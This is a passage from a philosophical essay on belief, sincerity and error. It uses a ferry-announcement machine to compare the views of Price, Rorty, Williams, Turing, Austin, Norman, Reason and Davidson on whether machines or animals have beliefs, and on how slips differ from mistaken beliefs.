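Rorty's reply does suggest a rival explanation, though. Perhaps the Mo'ans lack a demand that speakers justify their opinions to others, and Ada goes wrong when she can't satisfy Bram. Such a demand would be enough to start an argument between them, but it gives the wrong result when everyone has the same outdated timetable. If Ada says the ferry leaves at 9:40, she can satisfy everyone in the port, and by this standard nobody has said anything incorrect, even though the ferry leaves at 9:25. Rorty could say that a better-informed audience would not have accepted her reasons. But an audience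 is better informed about the ferry only if it is in a better position to get the departure time right, and getting it right is different from agreeing. Price seems to have the stronger argument here, though Rorty may be right that people acquire the norm of truth only by having to answer to others.

Price's account of how speakers could acquire it is similar. He proposes that they begin by praising those they agree with and criticising those they disagree with, as communal creatures already praise and criticise one another for other things. Bennett's bees, with their denials, do something like this. The account must explain disagreement without saying that one speaker thinks the other has said something false, and Price admits that this needs more explanation. If Ada and Bram want to travel together, we can explain their disagreement practically, because acting on her opinion means finishing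 their coffee and acting on his means running, and they can't do both. This explanation relies on the kind of shared project that Rorty insisted on.

### What the Mo'ans believe

As Price first described them, the Mo'ans express "the kind of behavioral dispositions which we would characterize as beliefs". The norm of sincerity would make little sense unless Ada had an opinion to be sincere about. Her opinion makes her leave the house at twenty past nine, and it would change if she saw the summer timetable. It therefore counts as a belief, if a belief is a state that responds to evidence and guides action.

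When Ada reaches the quay at half past nine, the berth is empty. She held her earlier opinion sincerely and on good grounds. If she still finds fault with it because the ferry left at 9:25, she is applying the norm of truth to herself, and it would be odd if she couldn't apply it to Bram. To remain a Mo'an, she must simply replace the old opinion with a new one, like the person in Davidson's example who stops believing in the coin without being surprised. So the Mo'ans have no arguments with their neighbours, and they also can't look back on an opinion that was reasonable at the time and judge that it was mistaken.

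In his reply to Rorty, Price grants that without a sense of engagement with others, nothing would count as an assertion, or even as an expression of opinion in the full sense. This concession is about what the Mo'ans do with words, so it doesn't follow that nothing in Ada's head sent her to the quay. The example gives good reason to think that assertion depends on treating other speakers as right or wrong. But the conclusion that Ada has no beliefs needs a further premise, such as Davidson's claim that belief requires a concept of truth.

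### Williams's machine

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1973), in *Deciding to Believe*, imagines a speaker with a different deficiency. He starts from five features of belief:

1. Beliefs aim at truth. They can be true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and to say "I believe it's raining" is to claim, perhaps with some reserve, that it is raining.
2. The simplest way to express a belief is to assert what one believes. Someone who believes that it is raining says "It's raining", and "I believe it's raining" does a more special job.
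3. Assertion is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. People have many beliefs that they never express, and they can assert what they don't believe.
4. Beliefs can be based on evidence. A person may believe one thing because she believes another, and Williams takes this "because" to be causal even when the one is a good reason for the other.
5. Beliefs help to explain what people do. A man who strides onto a bridge shows that he believes it safe, but only on the assumption that he doesn't want to end up in the river.

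His machine more or less has three of these: its states can be true or false, they lead to something like assertions, and some of them are based on others. It prints messages and has a device that separates what it puts forward as true from what it supposes for the sake of argument. Its sensors pick up information about its surroundings, and it moves from some states to others by a process at least somewhat like inference. It can do more than version 2 of the announcer, which only replaces one number with another.

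Williams nevertheless denies that the machine has beliefs. He calls its states B-states, a much impoverished relative of beliefs, because the machine can't be insincere. Its inner state leads directly to the print-out. If it prints 9:25 while in the state that normally produces 9:40, something has broken down. We can't say it was trying to make someone believe 9:25 while believing 9:40, because nothing in the machine would enable it to do that. A believer must be able to keep quiet about what it believes, and to say something else. Williams concludes that belief requires a will, at least in the sense of being able to decide what to say.

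For Williams, belief is the inner state that a person's assertions may represent or misrepresent. When a salesman says that a boat is sound, for example, the buyer wants to know whether he thinks so. Williams holds that the notion of belief loses much of its point where a speaker cannot misrepresent that state. He says the same about assertion, and puts the word in scare quotes when he applies it to the machine.

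None of this depends on a concept of truth. B-states can be false, true by accident, or true because of the way they came about. The machine lacks control over what it says. Davidson would count version 3 of the announcer as a thinker because it understands its own errors, but nothing in its description allows it to hold anything back, so by Williams's test it has only B-states. Davidson and Williams can't both be right about version 3 unless anything that understands its own mistakes must also be able to keep them to itself.

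Williams's machine also has no projects, a lack he passes over at this point, so its states can't explain what it does the way a belief about a bridge explains why someone walks across it. He treats the machine's inability to be insincere as the essential lack, but a speaker who sets out to mislead people must want something. A machine that became able to lie would therefore have acquired aims as well, and Williams would need further argument to show that the lying, and not the aims, had turned its B-states into beliefs.

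### Knowing without believing

Williams thinks his machine could know things, such as when the aircraft leaves. He is prepared to call a B-state knowledge if it is true because of how it came about. This reverses the usual order, in which knowledge is belief with something added. He blames that order on philosophers' fondness for situations like an examination, where the examiner already knows the answer and wonders whether the candidate knows it or merely believes it. Outside examinations, people more often want to find out who knows something they don't, such as when the ferry leaves, and that may be a machine.

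Williams supports this with an example of two people having an affair. The woman runs in and says of another man, "He knows." Her lover asks whether the man has good reasons for what he thinks, and she says he probably picked it up from the gossip next door. It would be absurd for her lover to reply that in that case the man doesn't know. "He knows" here means that the man has found out, that is, he has a true belief that reached him through a chain of information starting somewhere near the facts. Williams points out that the man does have a belief, but suggests that much of what we use the word "know" for would remain if the chain ended in a B-state instead.

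Davidson denied that his flight-information computer knew any departure times, since it had no idea what a flight was. Williams's machine is better connected to its surroundings, but he doesn't ask whether it understands what an aircraft is. This omission matters more in light of his later book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he observes that people can reliably pass on a sentence they don't understand, so that knowledge travels through speakers who don't have it. The clerk who reads out the German announcements tells German passengers when the ferry leaves without knowing what she has told them. If he is right, being a good source of information is not enough for knowing. Williams could answer that his machine also draws conclusions from its information, which a clerk with a phonetic script can't do. That is a better reason for calling it a knower than its usefulness to travellers.

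### Children who cannot yet lie

An eighteen-month-old child may not be able to lie. She sees the cat jump off the wall and says "Cat jump!" If full belief requires the ability to be insincere, she has only something like a B-state about the cat.

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams describes such a child differently. When an adult says "The cat just jumped off the wall", the child gains words for a belief that she already has in some form, because she saw the cat jump. Williams argues that the most primitive expressions of belief are spontaneous. People can usually decide whether to speak, but in the simplest cases what they say is just what they believe, so the utterance is "involuntary as to what". To lie, they must inhibit this tendency. Insincerity therefore depends on the expression of belief, as pretending to limp depends on limping. But then people must have beliefs to express before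 they can misstate them, and it is difficult to see how the ability to misstate them could be what makes them beliefs.

The most convincing difference between the child and the machine is that the child goes round the wall to look for the cat. Williams might also say that "in some form" allows for something less than full belief, as when he ascribes beliefs to animals in an impoverished sense. Or he might say that the child can already keep quiet, since she may refuse to say where the biscuit is long before it occurs to her to say that it's somewhere else. Her silence helps only a little, because *Deciding to Believe* requires the possibility of insincerity as well. It doesn't help that she will learn to lie in a year or two, because engineers could rebuild the announcer in that time, and nobody would credit it with beliefs today for that reason.

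The child also doesn't fit easily into Price's division. She can't yet break the norm of sincerity, and if someone asks how she knows about the cat, she has no answer. But when her uncle says that the cat is still on the wall, she may shout "No! Cat gone!" She is objecting to what he said, not correcting his vocabulary, before she can meet the two norms that the Mo'ans have. If this is typical, children don't pass through a stage like the Mo'ans' on the way to ordinary conversation, and Rorty has some support for his view that justifying claims by one's own standards comes later than dealing with other people's objections.

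For adults, unlike small children, speaking can also help settle what they believe. Williams points out that many of a person's thoughts are not yet definitely beliefs rather than guesses or wishes. Suppose a friend asks a man whether his brother will pay back the money. The man has hoped so and has sometimes doubted it, and now he has to consider what he is prepared to tell someone who will rely on his answer. By deciding what he can honestly assert, he also settles what he believes. To do this, he must be able to stop himself from saying what he would merely like to be true. The will therefore plays a part in forming some adult beliefs, though not in forming the child's belief that the cat has jumped.

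### A switch for withholding answers

Suppose the port fits version 2 with a switch that stops it from announcing departure times. If someone on the staff flips the switch, the staff are withholding the information, and the device has no more decided to keep quiet than a radio that somebody turns off. The engineers then add a rule that flips the switch in fog, so the device can have 9:40 in its table and not announce it, although every part is working. Because passengers dawdle, they add another rule that takes ten minutes off every announced time, so the device announces 9:30 when its table has 9:40.

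The device's inner state no longer leads directly to its output, and a mismatch between the two no longer shows that something has broken. But the device still isn't insincere, because the engineers decided to mislead the passengers and the device only carries out one more subtraction. Williams's condition concerns a speaker that decides what to say, and a gap between state and output isn't a decision.

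A more ambitious design comes closer to having beliefs. The engineers set the device the task of getting everyone aboard without a crush, and let it work out from past mornings which announcements do this best. On sunny days, when people linger at the café, it announces 9:30. On rainy days it announces 9:40. It raises the gangway at 9:40 on both. To explain its behaviour, an observer must now distinguish what it has registered about the ferry from what it announces, and must mention what it is set to achieve. This looks much more like belief, partly because of the false announcements, but equally because the device now uses the time in its table to raise the gangway as well as to produce sentences.

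Even this device may have no idea that passengers believe anything. It may output "9:30" only because that fills the gangway sooner. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams says that a speaker who asserts something insincerely intends the hearer to think the speaker believes it. One can't intend that without some idea of belief, and a liar who wants to plant a false belief seems to need some idea of falsehood too. So insincerity in the full sense seems to involve the concept that Davidson requires, although Williams doesn't require it himself. Refusing to answer takes much less, since a child may refuse only because she would rather go on playing.

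A person could lose the ability to lie or keep quiet and still have beliefs. Imagine that a drug makes a woman blurt out whatever she takes to be true, on any subject that comes up. She still believes that the ferry leaves at 9:40 and sets off in time to catch it. Williams could reply that she has a will and the drug is obstructing it, as her embarrassment shows. But suppose that some creature has been like this from birth. It still catches ferries, looks for things where it last saw them, and turns back when it finds a road closed. We would have little reason to deny that it has beliefs. Williams's condition is most persuasive for a machine that only talks, because what it says or declines to say is the only possible evidence that its states are more than the first stage of an output.

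### What it means for belief to aim at truth

Of Williams's five features, philosophers have argued most about the claim that beliefs aim at truth. His explanation of this claim is fairly modest, and the Harvard course handout *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011) argues that it doesn't capture the idea. What a person imagines can also be true or false, yet nobody imagines things in order to get them right. Williams also holds that believing something is the same as believing it to be true. The handout mentions that some philosophers think this fails for people who lack the concept of truth. If every belief really is a belief that something is true, a believer would need that concept. But Williams can be read as saying only that a believer treats what she believes as true. A child who reaches under the bed for a ball treats it as true that the ball is there, whether or not she can think about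 truth.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* gives three interpretations of the claim that belief aims at truth. The aim may be an intention of the believer, who means to accept something only if it is true. It may be a function of the processes that produce beliefs, somewhat as pumping blood is a function of the heart. Or it may be a norm that makes false beliefs incorrect. Only the first would obviously require the believer to have some grasp of the aim, and it is the least plausible of the three as an account of all belief. For example, a passenger who hears a ferry's horn believes that it has sounded without having set out to believe anything.

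Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, reject the literal interpretation for this reason. They use "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding something as true, which includes assuming and imagining as well as believing. Belief is regulated for truth, by which they mean that evidence tends to produce, strengthen and remove beliefs. People make assumptions, by contrast, because they are useful in an argument, and drop them when they stop being useful. Shah and Velleman add that thinking of an attitude as a belief also means applying the standard that it is correct if and only if it is true. Velleman had earlier tried to derive this standard from the way beliefs are regulated, but gave up after Shah objected that how something is regulated needn't determine how it ought to turn out.

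Shah and Velleman base their argument for including the standard on how people decide what to believe. When a president announces that another country has weapons of mass destruction, a listener who wonders "Should I believe that?" can answer only by considering whether the country has the weapons, not whether believing it would be pleasant or useful. They call this transparency. They argue that the regulation of belief can't explain it, because wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe. Regulation loose enough to allow for wishful thinking is too loose to explain why the listener considers only the truth, and if it were strict enough to explain that, no product of wishful thinking could be a belief. They conclude that the listener considers only the truth because she is thinking of the attitude as a belief, and so already applies the standard of truth to it.

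Not every believer has to understand that belief aims at truth. Anyone who describes a state as a belief must apply the standard of truth to it, and so must anyone who asks herself whether to believe something. But Shah and Velleman say that not every process that forms beliefs requires the believer to use the concept of belief. A child can therefore have a belief that is incorrect if false, although only her parents could call it incorrect. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* distinguishes two claims. One is that nobody understands what belief is without understanding that it aims at truth, and the other is that no attitude is a belief unless it aims at truth. Neither claim entails that every believer understands this aim.

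Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen thinks that even Shah and Velleman give the concept of belief too large a role. He argues that the debate about transparency wrongly assumes that we must explain it by the listener's thinking of an attitude as a belief. Without that assumption, a weaker version of the aim may be enough to explain transparency. Ordinary life gives this some support. A passenger who wonders whether the ferry has gone looks at the berth, and she need never ask what she ought to believe.

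Williams used the idea that beliefs aim at truth to argue that nobody can acquire a belief just by deciding to. If I could, I would know that I could acquire it whether or not it was true. I could then hardly regard the result as a belief, something supposed to represent how things are. This argument applies only to someone who can think about her own beliefs and where they came from. His second argument doesn't depend on such thoughts. A belief about one's surroundings must be able to arise because things are so and one's senses are working. A state that one could produce at will would lack this regular connection, and Williams says that it wouldn't qualify even as a B-state. The machine's states are therefore directed at truth in this second sense, although the machine has no view about them.

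Others doubt that belief has an aim. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, argues that the hypothesis explains neither why correct beliefs are true ones, nor why rational beliefs rest on evidence, nor why we can't believe at will. He thinks it does explain the corresponding facts about guessing. A contestant who guesses the weight of a cake is trying to get it right, and can decide when to guess. Believing isn't purposive in this way. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that there is any special kind of correctness for beliefs. He thinks our good reasons to avoid false ones come from moral or personal values that apply to everything else we do. *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013), however, defends a norm of truth and extends it to partial beliefs, such as thinking it fairly likely that the ferry will be late. If Owens and Papineau are right, beliefs would still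 be true or false, but no believer would need to grasp the aim of belief, because belief has none.

But a truth-directed process can't by itself turn something into a belief. Shah and Velleman say that such a process is enough to make a cognition truth-directed, but by "cognition" they mean a state in which someone already regards something as true. The sensor keeps version 2's table in line with the departures, at least when there are no gulls about. A harbour master who corrects the times on a blackboard every morning does the same for the blackboard, but the blackboard doesn't regard anything as true.

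## Slips and mistaken beliefs

If the harbour master's blackboard gives 9:04 for a ferry that leaves at 9:40, he may believe that the ferry leaves at 9:04, or he may know the right time and have swapped two digits when writing it. If he swapped the digits, the board is wrong but he has no false belief about the departure time, and he will correct the board as soon as a passenger points out the error.

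A slip is a failure to carry out what one meant or was set to do, with no false belief behind it. Someone with a mistaken belief may express it without slipping. If the harbour master had believed that the ferry left at 9:04, he would have chalked exactly what he meant to.

The difference between a slip and a mistaken belief matters when we use errors as evidence of what a speaker believes. Correct answers are weak evidence, because a reliable connection with the facts may be enough to explain them, as it is for a barometer's readings. But if a man runs to the quay at nine for a ferry that leaves at 9:40, we need his mistaken belief about the departure time to explain his hurry. We don't need a false belief to explain a slip. So if all of a speaker's errors are slips or breakdowns, they aren't evidence that it believes anything false. It may still have true beliefs, as the harbour master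 does, but its errors aren't evidence of those either.

### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, drew a related distinction between two kinds of error. He thought the objection that machines cannot make mistakes depends on confusing them. In one version of the objection, an interrogator could recognise the machine in Turing's test by its perfect arithmetic. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the test would make errors on purpose.

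An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave in a way its designers didn't intend. Philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which by definition never break down, and in this sense machines can't make mistakes. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine types a false proposition, which it can do even if it is working perfectly. For example, a machine that draws general conclusions from past cases will probably draw some false ones.

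Turing adds that a machine can make errors of conclusion only if its output has been given some meaning. On the May morning, version 1 of the announcer functioned perfectly, but its announcement was false because "9:40" stands for a time and "Holm" for an island. If the port played the same sounds at night to keep gulls off the roof, they wouldn't be false. Turing doesn't say who must supply the meaning. The people who read the output can do it, and then an error of conclusion may only be an error for an observer. Turing mentions a machine that only types "0 = 1" repeatedly. It makes an error of conclusion every time, but we have no reason to think it has a false belief about arithmetic.

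The two kinds of error can occur together. If a loose wire makes the announcer give 9:04 instead of 9:40, the device has malfunctioned and produced a false sentence. So Turing's second kind includes false sentences caused by slips as well as those that express mistaken beliefs.

A sum in the same paper shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a wrong answer. In a sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for 34,957 plus 70,764 and receives the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Someone would get 105,621 by forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds and doing everything else correctly, so the error looks like a slip by someone who knows how to add. But a machine could also have worked out the correct sum and then altered it to look human, a strategy Turing describes later in the paper.

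### Mistakes in performance

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) offers a way to separate the two cases by asking what needs correcting. She compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If there is margarine in the basket and both lists say "butter", the shopper should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should change his list. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention*, philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". The shopper has made a mistake in performance and the detective a mistake in judgement. Frost (2012) notes that Anscombe's distinction is usually understood in terms of direction of fit.

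The announcer's table can work like either list. If the table has 9:40 but the loudspeaker announces 9:04, the engineers repair the loudspeaker, just as the shopper exchanges the margarine. They change the table if it has 9:04 and the ferry leaves at 9:40, just as the detective changes his list. But the shopper can see for himself that the basket is wrong, while version 1 needs its engineers to decide what to correct. Version 2 has a rule for correcting the table but none for correcting the loudspeaker.

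In ordinary English, "mistake" covers both slips and mistaken beliefs. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin imagines a man who sets out to shoot his own donkey, which grazes in the same field as his neighbour's. In one version, he shoots the neighbour's donkey, thinking it is his own. In another, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he hits the neighbour's. Austin asks whether the man should say in each case that he did it "by mistake" or "by accident". "By mistake" fits the first version, where he had a false belief about which donkey he was aiming at, and "by accident" fits the second, where he had no such belief.

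Austin also describes a soldier who turns left at the order "Right turn". Austin says the soldier could have been paying attention and known his right from his left, and still have turned the wrong way. This is a mistake in the everyday sense, but a slip as defined here.

A single event can involve both a slip and a mistaken belief. Austin quotes the 1874 trial at Shrewsbury of an asylum attendant named Finney. Finney had asked a patient, Watkins, to get out of the bath when a new attendant distracted Finney with a question. Finney then reached down to run some water, turned the hot tap and scalded Watkins to death. He told the magistrate that he "made a mistake in the tap". According to the judge, he had also thought that Watkins was out of the bath. That belief was false, but turning the wrong tap required no false belief about taps. The jury acquitted Finney. Austin complains that the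 judge left it unclear whether any carelessness lay in turning the tap or in thinking that Watkins had got out.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about a thousand errors, some 200 of them from his own collection. He defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform. Someone who had recently been playing cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". A runner counting steps answered a woman's "Good morning" with "Thirty-three". Looking for a false belief that the words expressed would not help in either case.

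People notice many slips as they make them, sometimes just too late to stop. Norman infers that they have some mechanism for monitoring their actions, separate from whatever selects and performs them. But monitoring can fail if it checks the wrong thing. A van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror said, "Please adjust the window." Several times, the confused passenger asked what to do and the driver repeated the request with the same wrong word. Norman suggests that the driver was in effect checking the pronunciation of "window" and not the choice of word.

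The British psychologist James Reason (2008), in *The Human Contribution*, classifies errors by where a plan goes wrong. In a slip or a lapse, the person fails to carry out the plan or forgets part of it. In a mistake, the plan itself is inadequate. His medical examples include:

- a slip: a physician writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5
- a lapse: a nurse gives a dose late
- a rule-based mistake: a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems
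- a knowledge-based mistake: a junior doctor doesn't adjust the dose, because he doesn't realise that kidney disease makes this necessary

Rule-based mistakes include misapplying a rule that is usually good. For instance, a family doctor may overlook signs of meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic.

This classification doesn't quite match the distinction between slips and mistaken beliefs. The junior doctor may never have thought about kidneys, in which case he lacks a true belief but doesn't necessarily have a false one. And some of what psychologists call slips seem to involve getting the facts wrong. Norman counts typing text into a computer that is waiting for commands as a slip, although the person has misclassified the situation.

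One of Reason's cases is harder to classify. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." Reason counts this as a slip caused by a strong habit. If a passenger had asked what kind of bus it was, the driver would presumably have answered correctly, but he drove as if it were a single-decker. We can say that he briefly had a false belief, or that he had a true belief but did not act on it. His account at the inquest fits either description.

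### Errors that make sense

An error with a pattern suggests an underlying misunderstanding. Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to copy the numerals from 0 to 9. If the pupil writes them down at random, the teacher can get no further with him. If he sometimes gets one out of order, we speak of mistakes, though the difference between these two cases is one of frequency. If he reverses each pair, writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say that he has misunderstood.

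Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between random mistakes and systematic ones. Two reversed pairs on a page could be carelessness or the beginning of a pattern. He also says the teacher might wean the pupil off a systematic mistake as if it were a bad habit, so a pattern alone doesn't prove the pupil has misunderstood anything.

In notes written near the end of his life, Wittgenstein considers false beliefs that are too strange to count as mistakes. If a friend suddenly imagined that he had long been living in a place where he had never lived, Wittgenstein would call this a mental disturbance, perhaps a passing one. He suggests that a mistake has a ground as well as a cause, meaning that we can fit it in with what the person does know. Someone may be mistaken in thinking that there is a table in front of him. But if he wrongly believes that he has used this table every day for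 months, Wittgenstein says that this isn't a mistake.

A passenger who arrives too early because she misread the timetable has made a mistake in Wittgenstein's sense. She is right about the port, the day and what ferries do, and her false belief about the time fits with these true beliefs. Wittgenstein observes that certain false statements make it uncertain whether the speaker understands them. If someone at the ferry port said the boat reached Holm an hour before it left, we would wonder what he meant by "left" before we asked what had misled him.

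The announcer's error in May fits the rest of its table, because all the times come from the winter sheet. An engineer can therefore explain the error easily, but that explanation gives a cause and leaves open whether the device had a reason for saying 9:40. Version 3 can give the winter timetable as its reason, whereas for versions 1 and 2 the timetable is just where the number came from.

### One wrong time with three causes

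The announcer gives times by playing a recording of each digit. Suppose that it is winter, the Holm ferry leaves at 9:40, and the announcer gives 9:04. This could happen in at least three ways.

- The speaker unit is faulty. The table has 9:40, but the unit plays the last two digits in the wrong order.
- The device misapplies a rule. When the tide is very low, all ferries leave 36 minutes early, and a rule subtracts 36 minutes from the times in the table. The rule is a good one, but the device has applied it on a day with an ordinary tide.
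- The entry is wrong. The clerk who typed in the timetable reversed two digits, so the table has 9:04.

The wrong entry also began with a slip, but the clerk made it. The device then reproduces her error without malfunctioning, and a passenger who trusts the announcement forms a mistaken belief without making a slip.

We can find the cause by asking more questions and watching what happens when the ferry leaves. The table below assumes that the device has version 2's sensor and can use its times to advise passengers.

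| Cause | Ask again about Holm | Ask about the 10:15 to another island | "I'll be at the quay at 9:20. Can I catch the Holm ferry?" | The sensor registers the departure at 9:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty speaker unit | 9:04, or 9:40 if the fault comes and goes | 10:51 | Yes | No change |
| Misapplied rule | 9:04 while the rule is active | 9:39 | No, if the rule also affects advice | No change |
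| Wrong entry | 9:04 | 10:15 | No | The entry becomes 9:40 |

The simplest way to tell a slip from a mistaken belief is to ask again. People who have made a slip often correct it, while those with a false belief repeat what they said. If someone reads the harbour master's board back to him, he will say "No, nine-forty, sorry", unless he really thinks the ferry leaves at 9:04.

The question about catching the ferry tests whether the wrong time affects anything besides the announcement. If the speaker unit is faulty, the table still contains the right time, and advice based on it is correct. (Language models, too, can give a wrong answer even when they hold the right one.) If the entry is wrong, the error spreads to whatever the device works out from the departure time, such as which bus will connect on Holm. The effect of the misapplied rule depends on when the device applies it. If the device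 subtracts the 36 minutes only when it composes an announcement, its advice will be correct, but if it adjusts all its times each morning, the advice will be wrong too.

The ferry's actual departure is evidence that the time was wrong. Version 2 responds to it by replacing a wrong table entry, but if the error came from the faulty unit or the misapplied rule, nothing changes, because the table already has 9:40. Version 1 keeps even a wrong entry, so a failure to respond to evidence doesn't indicate that an error was only a slip. People also keep some false beliefs despite evidence against them, although they can usually say something about why it doesn't convince them.

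### What repetition can show

Suppose that slips occur independently of one another in 3% of the announcer's answers, whereas a wrong entry leads to a wrong answer 95% of the time. Someone asks about the Holm ferry ten times and gets nine wrong answers. The probabilities of exactly this result are:

- with slips alone: 10 × 0.03⁹ × 0.97, or about 2 in 10 trillion
- with a wrong entry: 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.32

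The factor of 10 is there because the one correct answer could come at any point in the series. The result is more than a trillion times as probable with a wrong entry as with independent slips.

Fewer questions are usually enough. A wrong answer is about 32 times as probable if the entry is wrong as if it is right. If only one entry in a thousand is wrong to begin with, the chance that this entry is wrong is about 3% after one wrong answer, 50% after two in a row, and 97% after three, so asking a second time is very useful. A correct answer is evidence that the entry is right, since it is about 19 times as probable if the entry is right as if it is wrong.

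The 3% is only an illustration. Norman gives no rates for the slips he studied, because observers select what they record. The assumption that slips are independent matters more. The driver who kept saying "window" made the same slip several times in one conversation, and making it once did not make it less likely the next time. Reason calls it a myth that errors are random, and says that the same situations keep producing the same kinds of error in different people. In his example, people are asked a series of questions with the answers "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", and then "What do you call the white of an egg?" Most answer "yolk". They don't believe that the yolk is the white, and asking more people in the same way would produce more of the same wrong answer.

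A mechanism can also get stuck. Turing's machine, for example, would type "0 = 1" over and over. If the speaker unit reverses the last two digits 95% of the time, the probability of nine wrong answers in ten is 0.32, the same as with a wrong entry. Ten more questions about the Holm ferry wouldn't help, because repeated errors count against scattered, independent slips but don't show whether the cause is a false belief or a stuck mechanism.

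Varying the question is a more useful way to tell a slip from a mistaken belief. A stuck speaker unit that turns a departure time of 9:40 into 9:04 also turns a fare of 9.40 into 9.04, because it distorts digits whatever they are about. A woman who believes that the ferry leaves at 9:04 gets the fare right, but she packs the night before and tells her sister on Holm to expect her early. Her error affects only what depends on the departure time.

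This is good evidence that her error isn't a slip, but a spreadsheet can behave the same way. If someone enters the wrong rent in one cell, every total that depends on it is wrong and the others are right. If the cell takes its figure from the landlord's records, an overnight update may even correct it. The tests show that the spreadsheet stored a wrong figure and used it in calculations. They would give the same results whether or not anything in the spreadsheet took the rent to be that amount.

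## Davidson's argument that belief requires a concept of truth

On Davidson's account, the spreadsheet doesn't take the rent to be any amount, because it has no idea that a figure can be wrong. He thinks that nothing has beliefs unless it understands that beliefs may be false, and that only creatures with a language can understand this. He argued for both claims in *Thought and Talk* (1975), which appeared in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013), and returned to them in *Rational Animals* and *The Problem of Objectivity* (1995). Put together, the argument runs:

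1. Anything that hopes, intends, doubts or has any other attitude to a proposition also has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs understands that a belief may be false.
3. Understanding this requires a concept of objective truth, the idea that how things are doesn't depend on what one believes.
4. Only someone who communicates with others in language can have that concept.
5. So anything that hopes, intends, doubts or believes has a language.

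Davidson thinks having a language means above all being able to interpret what other people say. He doesn't claim that every thought needs a corresponding sentence, and he allows that people have thoughts they can't find words for.

### Why one belief needs others

The first premise is the least controversial. Someone who is glad that a gun is loaded must believe that it is. Someone who only wonders whether it is loaded needn't believe that, but Davidson thinks she must still believe, for instance, that a gun is a weapon and a physical object that lasts for a while. She doesn't need any specific set of such beliefs, but without many of them, her thought wouldn't be about a gun.

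Davidson doubts that suitable behaviour is enough to show that a creature has a particular belief. He imagines a creature that seeks out sunny places, puts things out to dry and wears sunglasses. It would be easy to design a machine that did all this without having any thoughts. Before he credits the creature with the belief that the sun is shining, he wants evidence that it could believe this falsely. To do so, it would need some separate grasp of what the sun is and what shining is.

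In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson considers a dog that supposedly knows its master, who is also the president of the bank, is at home. He says we have no real idea how to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is at home. He admits that this doesn't prove that the dog has no thoughts. The example may show only that, without speech, the evidence leaves too many explanations open. He wants the stronger conclusion that the dog has no thoughts, so he needs the second and fourth premises.

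### A mistake from the creature's own point of view

Davidson reserves the word "concept" for cases in which it makes sense to speak of a mistake from the creature's own point of view. Many people would say that an animal has the concept of food if it reliably tells food from other things. Davidson objects that by this standard an earthworm would have the concepts of dry and moist, even though it has so little brain that each half of a worm cut in two behaves as the whole did. Tomato plants and sunflowers would also have the concepts of day and night.

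This is why he denies that a worm that eats poison has mistaken it for food. To make that mistake, the worm would have to classify the poison as food, and we don't need to suppose that it does, because the poison triggers eating. Davidson also gives the example of a hummingbird whose inherited programming makes it feed on red flowers, which tend to contain what it needs. If someone hangs up a red plastic flower and the bird flies to it, we can say that it thought there was nectar inside, but we can explain its flight just as well by saying that red things attract it.

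On Davidson's view, an animal's ability to learn doesn't show that it has beliefs. An animal that has been ill after eating a certain berry may avoid the berry from then on. It has learned how to act, without necessarily learning that anything is the case. It may even construct something like a map of its surroundings, but to be wrong in Davidson's sense, it would also need the idea that the map is a map of something.

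Judging that a berry is edible therefore means putting it into a class to which it may not belong, which is more than reacting to edible berries. Davidson concludes that anyone who applies a concept must know what it would be for the concept to apply truly, and so must have a concept of truth. He doesn't expect believers to be able to explain any of this, and says that their awareness that a thought may be false can be quite inarticulate.

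### Surprise

Davidson takes surprise to show an awareness of error, and he distinguishes it from being startled. A bang can startle a sleeping passenger who wasn't expecting anything. But a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised only if he recognises that he was wrong. *Rational Animals* claims that a creature has thoughts if and only if some things can surprise it.

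In the same essay, Davidson discusses Arthur, a character invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth, has no language, and never meets anyone, though people observe him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but it won't give. He tries again, more methodically, and fails again. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, after which the metal gives way. Weiss thinks this is strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs.

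Davidson complains that Weiss's wording begs the question, but he agrees that Arthur has beliefs about his beliefs if he is really surprised. This makes Davidson's view that belief requires language somewhat harder to defend. If Arthur is surprised, a creature that has never communicated with anyone can have the concept of a false belief. If he isn't, we need another explanation of the quarter of an hour, one that doesn't simply appeal to his inability to talk.

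### Why the concept should require language

*Thought and Talk* connects the concept of belief with interpreting a stranger. Suppose a visitor to a port is learning the local language by writing her own dictionary. She notices that a sailor calls out "brok" whenever a ferry comes in. One foggy morning he calls it out at a coal barge. She could decide that "brok" means "ferry, or barge in fog" and he was right, or that it means "ferry" and he made a mistake. If she treated everything he held true as true, her dictionary would fill with absurd entries. So although she has to assume that he is mostly right, she must attribute some of what he says to error.

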